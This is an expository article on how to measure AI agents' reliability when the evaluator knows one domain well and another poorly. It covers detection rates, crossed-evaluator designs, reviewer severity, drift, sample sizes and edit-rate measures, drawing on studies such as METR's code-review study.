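# Measuring how reliable AI agents are inside and outside the evaluator's field of expertise

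## What is being compared, and why raw counts mislead

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) and tools such as a web browser or database to carry out a task in several steps with limited human direction. Organisations have started to give agents professional work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search a hospital patient's record and decide questions such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The person who asked for the work often has to judge its quality, and usually does so informally, by looking through the output, fixing what is wrong, and forming an impression from how much there was to fix.

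The same method can compare an agent's work in two fields. An accountant acting as the evaluator, the person who checks the agent's work, might give an agent 100 bookkeeping tasks and 100 contract law tasks, and count the errors and corrections in each batch. Bookkeeping is the familiar domain, where the accountant could do and check the tasks competently without the agent, and contract law is the unfamiliar domain, where the accountant could do neither. Even if the accountant finds 16 errors in the bookkeeping and only 6 in the contract work, the agent may well be no better at law, because an accountant will miss many legal errors that a lawyer would catch.

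### The terms

An error is anything in the agent's output that departs from what a competent specialist would accept, whether or not anyone notices it. The detection rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of actual errors that the evaluator finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that the evaluator wrongly marks as an error.

A correction is a change to the agent's work, or an instruction to change it, made because the evaluator found something wrong. In practice, a tally of corrections also includes changes of taste, such as a reworded sentence, since few people sort their edits by motive. A residual error is one that remains after review and correction. These errors reach the client or patient, so they are usually what the evaluator would most like to know about, but neither count measures them.

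An intervention is any act by which a person stops, redirects or takes over from a running agent. People intervene for many reasons other than error, such as when the agent is slow or is about to send an email they want to read first. Chatrath and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include reviewing and approving finished work. In their clinical test of 16 agent systems, the amount of human involvement needed depended on more than accuracy. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first one's cases and 29.6% of the second's to bring the combined reliability of agent and clinician up to 76%. An agent needs less checking than an equally accurate one if its wrong answers are easier to tell apart from its right ones.

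### Two relations

Two lines of arithmetic connect what the evaluator counts to what the agent did:

> errors found = errors made × detection rate
>
> corrections = (errors found × share acted on) + changes made for false alarms or taste

Suppose an agent makes 20 errors per 100 tasks in each domain, with at most one error per task. In the familiar domain, the evaluator finds 16 of the 20 errors and fixes them all. In the unfamiliar domain, the evaluator finds six and, being less confident there, fixes only four. The numbers in the table are invented, and they assume that every fix works and that no unnecessary change breaks anything.

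| Per 100 tasks | Familiar domain | Unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Errors found | 16 | 6 |
| Found errors acted on | 16 | 4 |
| Changes for false alarms or taste | 6 | 8 |
| Corrections | 22 | 12 |
| Residual errors | 4 | 16 |

The delivered work is four times worse where the evaluator knows less, and eight of the twelve corrections changed something that was already right. Yet both counts make the agent look better there.

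The distortion can also hide a real difference. At a detection rate of 30%, the agent would have to make more than 53 errors per 100 unfamiliar tasks before the evaluator found as many as the 16 they found in the familiar ones. Nor does the count of 6 point to any particular number of actual errors. An agent that made 7.5 errors per 100 tasks, checked by someone who caught 80% of them, would produce the same 6. Telling these cases apart takes a separate measurement of the detection rate, which is the business of the methods for estimating missed errors. The detection rate does not have to be high for the comparison to be fair, though. Dividing one domain's count by the other's gives

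> ratio of errors found = ratio of errors made × ratio of detection rates

so an evaluator who catches half the errors in both domains still gets the ratio right.

Even people who know the subject miss some errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with degrees and teaching experience to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some of the ratings with planted errors, each at least two points off on a five-point scale, and kept only the 26 that a viewer could verify from the video. They told the raters that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. The raters' agreement scores separated planted errors from correct ratings with an AUC of 0.77. This means, roughly, that if one picks a planted error and a correct rating at random, the raters will have agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time, compared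 with 50% for guessing. The researchers also measured whether the raters' own scores moved towards the planted ones. It makes sense to measure this separately because noticing an error and acting on it are different terms in the second relation.

The detection rate depends on the evaluator's effort as well as their knowledge. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that polished answers still encourage people to assume they are correct, and that double-checking can take up the time the tool saved. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that a human check works only as well as the reviewer's trust matches the agent's actual reliability. Someone who reads the counts of 16 and 6 as a measure of that reliability will probably trust the agent more on unfamiliar work and check that work less carefully, even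 though they already miss 14 of the 20 errors in it.

### The same problem in hospitals

Medical error counts have the same problem. In 1996 the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in eight hospital units, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises. Recorded rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. She expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to record more (a correlation of 0.74). She thought this was because staff in the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes. This is supported by the correlation with coaching, which was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that investigators also found in patients' charts. The sample was small,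 and Edmondson accepted that her data could not separate the errors staff made from the errors anyone detected.

Other medical counts show the same pattern. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits recorded higher infection rates. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* pooled 16 studies that reported how many patients had a CT scan for blood clots in the lungs. The share of patients scanned accounted for 69% of the variation between studies in how often doctors found a clot. Part of this correlation may exist because doctors scan more when they see more signs of trouble. But the correlation disappeared when the analysis left out clots confined to the smallest branches of the lung arteries, which suggests that the extra scans mostly found small clots. If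 agents' errors follow the same pattern, a count of all errors will depend more on the evaluator than a count of serious failures will.

### Newspapers, and models that know more than their supervisors

The novelist Michael Crichton named the everyday version of this problem in an April 2002 talk, *Why Speculate?* (Crichton, 2002). He described a reader who opens a newspaper to an article on a subject he knows well and finds it full of mistakes. The reader then moves on to foreign affairs and trusts what he reads there: "You turn the page, and forget what you know." Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and joked that the famous name made the idea sound more important. He contrasted the effect with the courtroom maxim that a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything.

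Some writers have applied the idea to AI. In Nielsen's *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, the user opens a new chat where Crichton's reader turned the page. Rupert (2026), a web developer, writes that AI seems like a genius until you ask it about something you know. These are anecdotes, and Crichton also told his audience at the start that he would offer no data. The limited evidence looks mixed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering an AI system's fabrications had left their trust unchanged, while 31% reported losing a significant amount of it. Unchanged trust need not be amnesia, since some of those participants may have been wary all along. Unlike Crichton's reader, one participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas where they had no knowledge.

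An evaluator who logged every error in a spreadsheet would still arrive at 16 and 6, so these counts can mislead even without the forgetting that Crichton blamed. His courtroom maxim also assumes that a newspaper's foreign desk is as bad as its science desk, but a newspaper may cover one subject well and the other badly.

AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight, the question of how people can supervise systems that may outdo them at most of the skills a task requires. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, asked how people could tell whether a model that knows more about illness than they do is giving the best health advice it can. She proposed "sandwiching", an experiment in which researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce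 the judgements of the more capable one. Her examples included people who cannot code supervising a programming model, and people who speak only one of two languages supervising a translation model.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with existing answer keys in place of the experts. With help from a fallible chat assistant, participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read. They beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each for knowing or reading too much. On the exam questions, the excluded person had been recruited as a non-expert but scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other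 four. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Sandwiching gives different people the same task, so any difference in the errors they catch comes from the people. The two-domain comparison instead gives one evaluator tasks from a familiar and an unfamiliar domain. This is much easier to run because the same person serves as both expert and novice, but the agent's performance can change between domains along with the evaluator's ability to spot errors. There is also no specialist to grade the unfamiliar work at the end.

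### Three assumptions

The evaluator would find the same number of errors in both domains, apart from chance differences, if three conditions held. A difference beyond chance shows only that at least one of them does not hold.

1. **The evaluator detects errors equally well in both domains.** Anyone who reads 16 against 6 as a difference in the agent is relying on this. It is unlikely on its face. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on chess masters, radiologists and other experts, whose accuracy rests on recognising patterns particular to their field, and those patterns are no help outside it. Expertise does not guarantee detection at home either. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, describe a "verification gap" that opens when an agent's output is too long and complex for its user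 to check efficiently, and lack of time can cause that as easily as lack of knowledge.

2. **The agent does equally well in both domains.** Anyone who carries the familiar error rate over to unfamiliar work, as Crichton's maxim recommends, is relying on this. Performance can be uneven even within one job. When Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write requirements for websites, its documents met 60% of the intended requirements in the product overview and 35% in the section on user experience. They suspect that the later sections suffered because the user's wishes were harder to infer, in which case part of the gap comes from the instructions and not from the agent's skill.

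3. **The evaluator's knowledge does not change what the agent produces.** Both readings need this one. Zhou and colleagues also describe a "specification gap": users leave out requirements because they do not know that they matter, or have no time to spell them out. An accountant asking for a set of accounts will mention the rule that the agent would otherwise have missed, and may stop it halfway when it starts down the wrong path. The same accountant asking for a contract can do little of either. The agent may then make more errors in the unfamiliar domain because of who is directing it, a possibility that studies of users' expertise have tested directly.

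## Choosing tasks, domains and evaluators

An accountant can make counts of 16 and 6 easier to interpret by planning the comparison. Most of the choices take little effort, but they must be made before the agent starts work.

### Rating familiarity

Rating familiarity for each pair of evaluator and task is better than relying on job titles, which are a poor guide to what someone can check. An accountant who has spent ten years on payroll may never have consolidated a foreign subsidiary's accounts, but may know more about leases than a newly qualified lawyer. The rating should come before the evaluator sees the agent's output, because someone who has struggled to follow the output may then rate the task as less familiar than it was.

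*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI coding tools in which developers rated their expertise before each task. They rated their experience with that type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert), the same number of levels Anthropic uses to rate users' expertise. They also rated, from 1 to 3, how much of the task they could do from memory without looking things up. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, yet their ratings still varied from task to task, and one said the AI had found a function in the project that they had not known existed. The researchers set the cutoff between high and low familiarity to make two groups of similar size. Someone comparing domains needs a fixed cutoff instead, such as whether the evaluator could do the task competently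 without the agent.

Self-ratings of expertise can be unreliable because people who know little about a subject may not realise how little. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, used publication records instead. They ran a grant competition at an American medical school in which 142 researchers scored proposals on endocrine disease. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, which the team compared with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers. Evaluators who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than those who had. On the keyword measure, scores were about one point higher when the proposal was furthest from the evaluator's own work than when it was closest, so simply dividing evaluators into insiders and outsiders would have missed much of the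 effect.

### Choosing comparable tasks

The tasks in the two domains should be similar in length and difficulty. If the bookkeeping tasks take twenty minutes and the contracts take two days, the agent will probably make more errors in the contracts simply because there is more to get wrong. Someone who knows the domain has to judge how long and how difficult its tasks are. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on work from 44 occupations, experts in each occupation rated the tasks for difficulty and estimated how long they would take. Their estimates averaged seven hours.

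Hours are easier to compare across fields than difficulty ratings, since a lawyer's 4 out of 5 may not mean the same as a biologist's. Specialists' estimates of time are rough but useful. The developers studied by Becker and colleagues forecast how long each task would take them without AI, and their forecasts correlated with the time the tasks took (r = 0.59). A task that people finish quickly may still be hard for an agent, so matching tasks on hours only partly controls for difficulty.

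The tasks in both domains should also be about equally easy to check. Deciding whether an indemnity clause is too broad takes more judgement than checking whether a ledger balances. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, compared two reviewers who watched recordings of an AI agent conducting job interviews. The reviewers largely agreed on whether the video had frozen but disagreed widely on how much delay in the agent's replies was too much. If one domain's checklist is mostly factual and the other's is mostly a matter of judgement, the count for the second will depend more on who reviews it.

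Contracts short enough to match with bookkeeping tasks may be unusual, in which case the result will apply only to contracts like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, offers models that estimate how difficult each test item is. As ExecutiveGov explains, the paper distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar ones. An evaluator who wants to measure performance on contract work in general should draw tasks at random from real contract work, then use the estimated hours to adjust for differences in length. Matching is better for an evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent is worse at law than at bookkeeping, other things equal.

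### Keeping the agent fixed

The agent should have the same model version, tools and general instructions in both domains. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its documents more rigorously, and this alone raised its win rate against human professionals by 5 percentage points. If an accountant improves the prompt after finishing the bookkeeping tasks and before starting on the contracts, the effect of the new prompt will look like a difference between the domains. Running the tasks from both domains in random order over the same few days avoids this. It also guards against changes the user cannot see, since a vendor can update a model without changing its name, as Zhang and Esposito point out.

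The instructions for individual tasks are harder to equalise, because the accountant will write better ones for bookkeeping than for contracts. One remedy is to have a specialist in each domain write the instructions in a common format and evaluators judge only the finished work. This shows how the agent performs when competent people direct it. To find out how it performs when an accountant asks for a contract, the accountant should write both sets of instructions and a lawyer should judge the contracts.

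### Hiding who did the work

People often rate work lower when they believe AI produced it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In another experiment it cites, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when the label attributed them to AI.

The effect is not universal. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels showing the author's job title and whether the author had used AI. The AI label made no detectable difference, but engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it appeared to come from a senior colleague. Butler and colleagues think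 the AI label had no effect because almost all the participants (98%) used AI to write code. They cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which only reviewers who had not adopted AI marked down AI-assisted colleagues. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the label, which would have weakened its effect, but Butler and colleagues did not check how many noticed it.

If the penalty depends on how normal AI is in the evaluator's profession, it could distort a comparison between domains. Lawyers who distrust AI and programmers who use it daily would report different numbers of errors in equally good work. It is easy to withhold the source, though evaluators may still guess it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files they showed to graders, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called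 itself Grok. The researchers left these signs in because removing them would have changed the work the graders were judging.

Hiding who produced each piece of work achieves little if the evaluators know that all of it comes from the agent, so people should produce some of it. Human work also provides a baseline. If an evaluator rejects a third of competent professionals' work, a similar rejection rate for the agent is not evidence that the agent is worse than those professionals.

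### METR's study of code reviewers

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a study that put several of these choices into practice. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with an automated grader that tests whether an agent's code fixes each problem. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written code changes (pull requests) as they would in their normal work. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers knew that some changes were human-written, but not which ones.

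The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. They also judged these changes to be 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over details. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. After this adjustment, the agents still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, compared with 35 points lower without it. Some rejections were for poor style, but others were for code that did not solve the problem or broke something else.

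Evaluators who judge several attempts at the same problem may become stricter or more lenient with repetition. To test for this, METR spread the agents' attempts over separate rounds, and found no sign that maintainers' acceptance rates changed from one round to the next. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change the automated grader had failed. It checked this on a small sample covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where a maintainer would have accepted a change the grader had failed.

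The baseline is the weakest part of the calculation because its rate of 68% comes from only 47 changes, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%. The gap seems unlikely to disappear, but its size is less certain than the published standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

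Unlike in real code review, the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and the agents had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the agents' faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24 points apply to an earlier generation of agents.

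With only one evaluator per domain, an apparent difference between domains may be a difference between evaluators. Across three projects, the adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, and another reviewed all the Sphinx changes. The agents may have written worse code for pytest, or its maintainer may have been stricter. The 47 human changes spread over the three projects are probably too few to tell.

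### Two specialists, two domains

A crossed design deals with this by having specialists from both domains judge the same set of outputs, which includes work from each domain. Suppose an agent completes 100 law tasks and 100 biology tasks, and a lawyer and a biologist each check all 200 without seeing each other's marks. The numbers below are invented.

| Errors found | Law tasks | Biology tasks |
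|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 24 | 8 |
| Biologist | 9 | 18 |

Working alone, the lawyer would have reported 24 errors against 8 and concluded that the agent is three times worse at law. The biologist would have reported 9 against 18 and concluded that it is twice as good at law. With all four numbers, it is possible to separate the agent's performance from the evaluators' expertise. The insiders found (24 + 18) ÷ 2 = 21 errors on average and the outsiders found (9 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8.5, so insiders found 12.5 more. Averaged over both evaluators, the law tasks yielded 16.5 errors and the biology tasks 13, a difference of 3.5. These two differences account for what each evaluator would have reported alone:

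> lawyer: 24 − 8 = 3.5 + 12.5
>
> biologist: 9 − 18 = 3.5 − 12.5

Most of the lawyer's 16-error gap therefore came from the lawyer's own expertise. Comparing only the insiders' counts, 24 and 18, would overstate the difference between the two sets of tasks, because the lawyer found more errors than the biologist overall, an average of 16 per domain against 13.5. Subtracting that difference of 2.5 from the 6-error gap between the insiders leaves 3.5, which is the better estimate of how the two sets of tasks differ.

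This arithmetic assumes that expertise raises the number of errors found by the same amount in each field. Since detection is a rate, it may be more natural to assume that expertise multiplies the number by the same factor. Insiders would then find about 2.4 times as many errors as outsiders, and the law tasks would yield about 1.2 times as many as the biology tasks. The conclusion is much the same, but four numbers are too few to tell which assumption is right. It is also hard to generalize from one lawyer and one biologist, so it is better to have several of each.

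Even in a crossed design, evaluators count only the errors they find. If lawyers catch 90% of the errors in law and biologists catch 60% of those in biology, the agent will look too weak at law compared with biology. An outsider's count may also include false alarms, so a specialist should confirm each reported error.

Boudreau and colleagues ran a large, real grant competition in which evaluators from inside and outside a field judged the same work, though it involved no AI and only one field. Each of the 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150, without knowing who had written them. Because about 14 evaluators scored each proposal, the analysis could separate a harsh evaluator from a weak proposal. The same evaluator tended to give lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Boudreau and colleagues argue that experts notice more of a proposal's problems.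 They had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, so they could not show that the lower scores were the right ones. But noise alone would not explain the pattern, since it would have made outsiders' scores more scattered without making them higher on average.

### Evaluator severity

The lawyer's 16 errors per domain against the biologist's 13.5 may reflect a difference in evaluator severity, which is how strictly one evaluator scores compared with another who sees the same work. Researchers who study exam marking have long estimated severity with a method called the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and AI models that rate summaries on a five-point scale. In words, its equation is

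> log odds of giving the next higher score = quality of the work − severity of the evaluator − severity of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale

In this model, a strict evaluator lowers the odds of a higher score by the same factor for every piece of work. Using an AI model as the second evaluator does not avoid the problem. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva (2026) had nine language models rate hate speech and found that they differed systematically from human raters, including in how strict they were.

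Zhang and Esposito show how much severity can matter for an agent in commercial use. They studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video for a recruitment firm called micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews on nine aspects of performance, such as audio quality and the handling of interruptions. The paper treats each score as a sum:

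> score = reliability of the agent + severity of the reviewer + noise

One reviewer scored interviews from every batch, with a new batch about every two weeks. A second reviewer joined in late May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on. On the batches they shared, the second reviewer's scores were on average 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

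The agent's raw average scores hardly changed, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations per month. After adjusting for how strict each reviewer was, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. The stricter reviewer had arrived as the agent was getting better, and the two changes cancelled out in the raw averages. The first reviewer's scores alone, which need no adjustment, also improved. In the firm's support records, complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues.

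The adjustment was possible only because the two reviewers overlapped. If one person had scored every interview in March and another every interview in August, the difference between the averages would have been

> change in average score = change in the agent + difference in severity

with two unknowns and one measurement. Interviews from the same batch supply the missing measurement, because the agent is the same for both reviewers there. This requires the firm to assign interviews without regard to difficulty. If the lawyer checks only law and the biologist only biology, the comparison between domains has the same two unknowns, with the difference between the domains in place of the change in the agent. When time is short, it is enough for some of the work in each domain to go to both evaluators.

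A single correction for each reviewer would not have worked either. The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than the first on latency (delays in the agent's replies), but only 0.13 stricter on how the agent structured the conversation. The second reviewer was more lenient about critical failures, such as lost data, flagging them in 2.0% of interviews compared with the first reviewer's 5.0%. The gap in overall scores also varied somewhat between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90. Evaluators in a two-domain comparison may also be strict about different things, so it makes sense to estimate their strictness separately for each kind of error.

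The adjusted scores still depend on whom the agent interviewed. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May, and the recordings came with no information about the job or the candidate. Some of the apparent change in the agent could therefore come from a change in the mix of interviews. The adjustment also does not show which reviewer was right, and it would miss any change in standards that both reviewers shared.

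### How long a result stays valid

An agent's reliability can drift after the evaluation ends. Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly this happened to Zara at times when the firm's records showed no new release. The typical unexplained movement in one week was 0.086 standard deviations. Random movements partly cancel out, so their variances add up, not their sizes:

> uncertainty after h weeks = √(initial uncertainty² + h × 0.086²)

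The uncertainty was about 0.05 standard deviations at first and grew to a total of 0.20 after five weeks, as large as the biggest change the researchers saw around any release. By then the firm could not have told, without a new evaluation, whether a change of that size had happened.

Five weeks is a loose estimate, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks, and it applies to one agent over one summer. The steady drift in the formula is also a simplification, because most of the unexplained movement came in a single jump in late May. An unrecorded change by the firm, an update by the vendor or a change in the candidates could have caused that jump. A month-old result may therefore still be accurate, or it may have suddenly gone out of date. Repeating a small test at regular intervals, and after every known update, is safer than relying on an expiry date.

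### How many tasks

Suppose the agent makes an error in 10% of tasks in one domain and 20% in the other. Planners usually aim for 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. A standard approximation, with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, is

> tasks per domain ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. For 10% and 20% this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 196. A table from a Cambridge research unit, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, puts the figure at 201. The accountant's 100 tasks per domain would detect such a difference only about half the time. Larger differences need far fewer tasks, with 64 per domain enough to tell 10% from 30%. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does the same kind of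 calculation.

These figures assume that the evaluator finds every error. If the evaluator catches only half of the errors in each domain, the comparison is still fair, but the observed rates fall to 5% and 10%, and telling them apart takes about 430 tasks per domain.

The two domains also contain different tasks, so a comparison between law and biology has to use overall averages. When two agents attempt the same tasks, their results can be compared task by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this reduces the noise if both agents tend to do badly on the same tasks. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program computer games, 84 tasks were enough to detect a typical difference of 9.2 percentage points between two models compared task by task. Comparing only their averages would have required a difference of 18.3 points. In a crossed design, the lawyer and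 the biologist judge the same contracts, so measuring the effect of expertise takes fewer tasks than measuring the difference between the domains.

Related tasks give less information than independent ones. Ten contracts for one client, for example, may all contain the same mistake. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct margin of error was three times as large as the one that ignored the grouping. Repeated runs of the same task also give less information than independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment with 36 programming tasks, each run 13 times. Results within a task were so similar that the 468 runs gave only as much information as 38 to 195 independent runs, depending on the model and the measure. Adding tasks would have helped more than adding repetitions.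 Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual formulas for error bars are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred tasks, so an evaluator with 50 tasks should use exact or Bayesian methods.

Checking a large number of tasks can also take so long that the result is out of date. In *GDPval*, graders took over an hour to compare two pieces of work. At an hour per task, a specialist checking 200 tasks in each of two domains would need 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, which is twice as long as the evaluation of Zara stayed informative. Sharing the tasks among more specialists, with some overlap, shortens the wait. Recording more than whether the work contains an error, such as how long it would take to repair, also helps because fewer tasks can then be enough to detect the same difference.

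## Counting errors and corrections

If a wrong exchange rate in a set of accounts makes nine totals wrong and takes 20 minutes to fix, an evaluator could record it as one error, nine errors or 20 minutes of correction time. Anyone comparing an agent's reliability across two domains has to choose a way of counting before the work starts and use it in both, because the choice can change which domain the agent appears more reliable in, or which agent appears more reliable.

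### Seven measures

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per task | errors found ÷ tasks | How much each error matters |
| Share of tasks with a serious error | tasks with at least one serious error ÷ tasks | Small errors, and whether a bad task has one serious error or ten |
| Corrections per task | corrections ÷ tasks | Errors the evaluator noticed but left alone |
| Interventions per hour | interventions ÷ hours the agent ran | Whatever goes wrong while nobody is watching |
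| Edit rate | fewest edits that produce the accepted version ÷ length of the work | The importance of each edit, and the time it took |
| Repair time | minutes of work needed to make the output usable | Harm the agent did before anyone repaired its work |
| Share of output kept | delivered words that survive ÷ words delivered | Work the agent left out |

All seven measures depend on the detection rate. An accountant who overlooks most of the errors in a contract will also change fewer words, finish sooner and keep more of the agent's text.

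The number of corrections and interventions also depends on the evaluator's habits. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight, for example, will not intervene at all. The rate at which users push back in coding sessions has the same weakness. Counting interventions per hour also favours slow agents. If two agents each need two interventions on the same task, one that takes 20 minutes has a rate of six per hour, while one that takes two hours has a rate of one. Interventions per task are therefore worth reporting as well.

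### How much the evaluator changed

Edit rates come from machine translation, where people often correct a program's output by hand. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined the translation edit rate (TER) as

> TER = fewest edits that turn the machine's version into a reference translation ÷ average number of words in the reference translations

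An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words, and every edit counts equally. In one example, the reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week", while the machine output begins "this week the Saudis denied" and omits "American" later in the sentence. Correcting the output takes one move, two replacements and one insertion. Those 4 edits, divided by the 13 words in the reference, give a rate of 31%.

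Most of those edits are unnecessary, since the machine's sentence was fluent and lacked only one word. Snover and colleagues proposed a second version, HTER, in which a person edits the machine's output until it reads well and has the right meaning. A program then counts the edits using the edited text as the reference. Restoring "American" would take one edit, for a rate of 8%. Across 100 sentences from two translation systems, the average rate fell from 49.6% with four existing references to 33.5% with edited ones.

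HTER is the better model for agents, because there are usually many acceptable ways to write a contract. But it only works if the editors change no more than they have to. Snover and colleagues coached their editors to do this, and warn that edit rates are much higher without coaching. Their editors also missed some errors, mostly small slips. Other editors, who checked the corrected sentences without seeing the machine's output, changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, which raised the measured edit rate.

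The edit rate also depends on the denominator. Snover and colleagues divided the number of edits by the length of the original references, so that editors could not improve a score by writing longer sentences. If an evaluator divides by the length of the agent's own output instead, padding that output lowers the edit rate. If no specialist has written a reference version, it is safer to report the number of edits per task. For code, people usually count changed lines, but this count can be a poor measure of effort, since renaming one variable can change 200 lines in a minute and finding one faulty line can take an afternoon.

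### How long the repair takes

Repair time shows how much work the agent saved, especially as a share of the time the task would have taken without it:

> repair ratio = minutes to make the agent's work usable ÷ minutes to do the task without the agent

A ratio above 1 means that starting from scratch would have been quicker. The evaluator should log checking time separately from fixing time, since someone has to check even perfect work.

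METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, gives an early estimate of repair time. METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each one usable, slightly more than half the time the task had taken from scratch.

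Only four of the 15 attempts passed the tests. METR estimated that those four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, which implies about 48 minutes for the eleven that failed. It also sorted the problems into five types: faults in the core function, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other weaknesses in the code. Passing attempts had 3.3 of the five types on average, and failed attempts had about 4.2. The failed attempts were therefore about 30% worse by number of problem types, but over 80% worse by repair time.

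These repair times are rough estimates by METR's own reviewers, who compared the agent's code with the developers' solutions but did not time actual repairs. Both projects set high standards for tests and documentation, so some of the 15 attempts might have been good enough for less demanding projects. METR also spent little effort on improving the agent.

### What later models have changed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and newer agents produce usable code much more often. In METR's later study, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed automated tests, though those changes were far smaller. *FrontierCode*, a benchmark from the company Cognition, directly tests whether a project could merge an agent's code. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and divided the grading criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging the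 code, and non-blockers, such as style (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Code that fails any blocker scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

Cognition has since released version 2.0, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists as a separate benchmark, so its scores are not comparable with the June ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scores 49.1% on version 2.0, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also improved on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, scoring 41.3% compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

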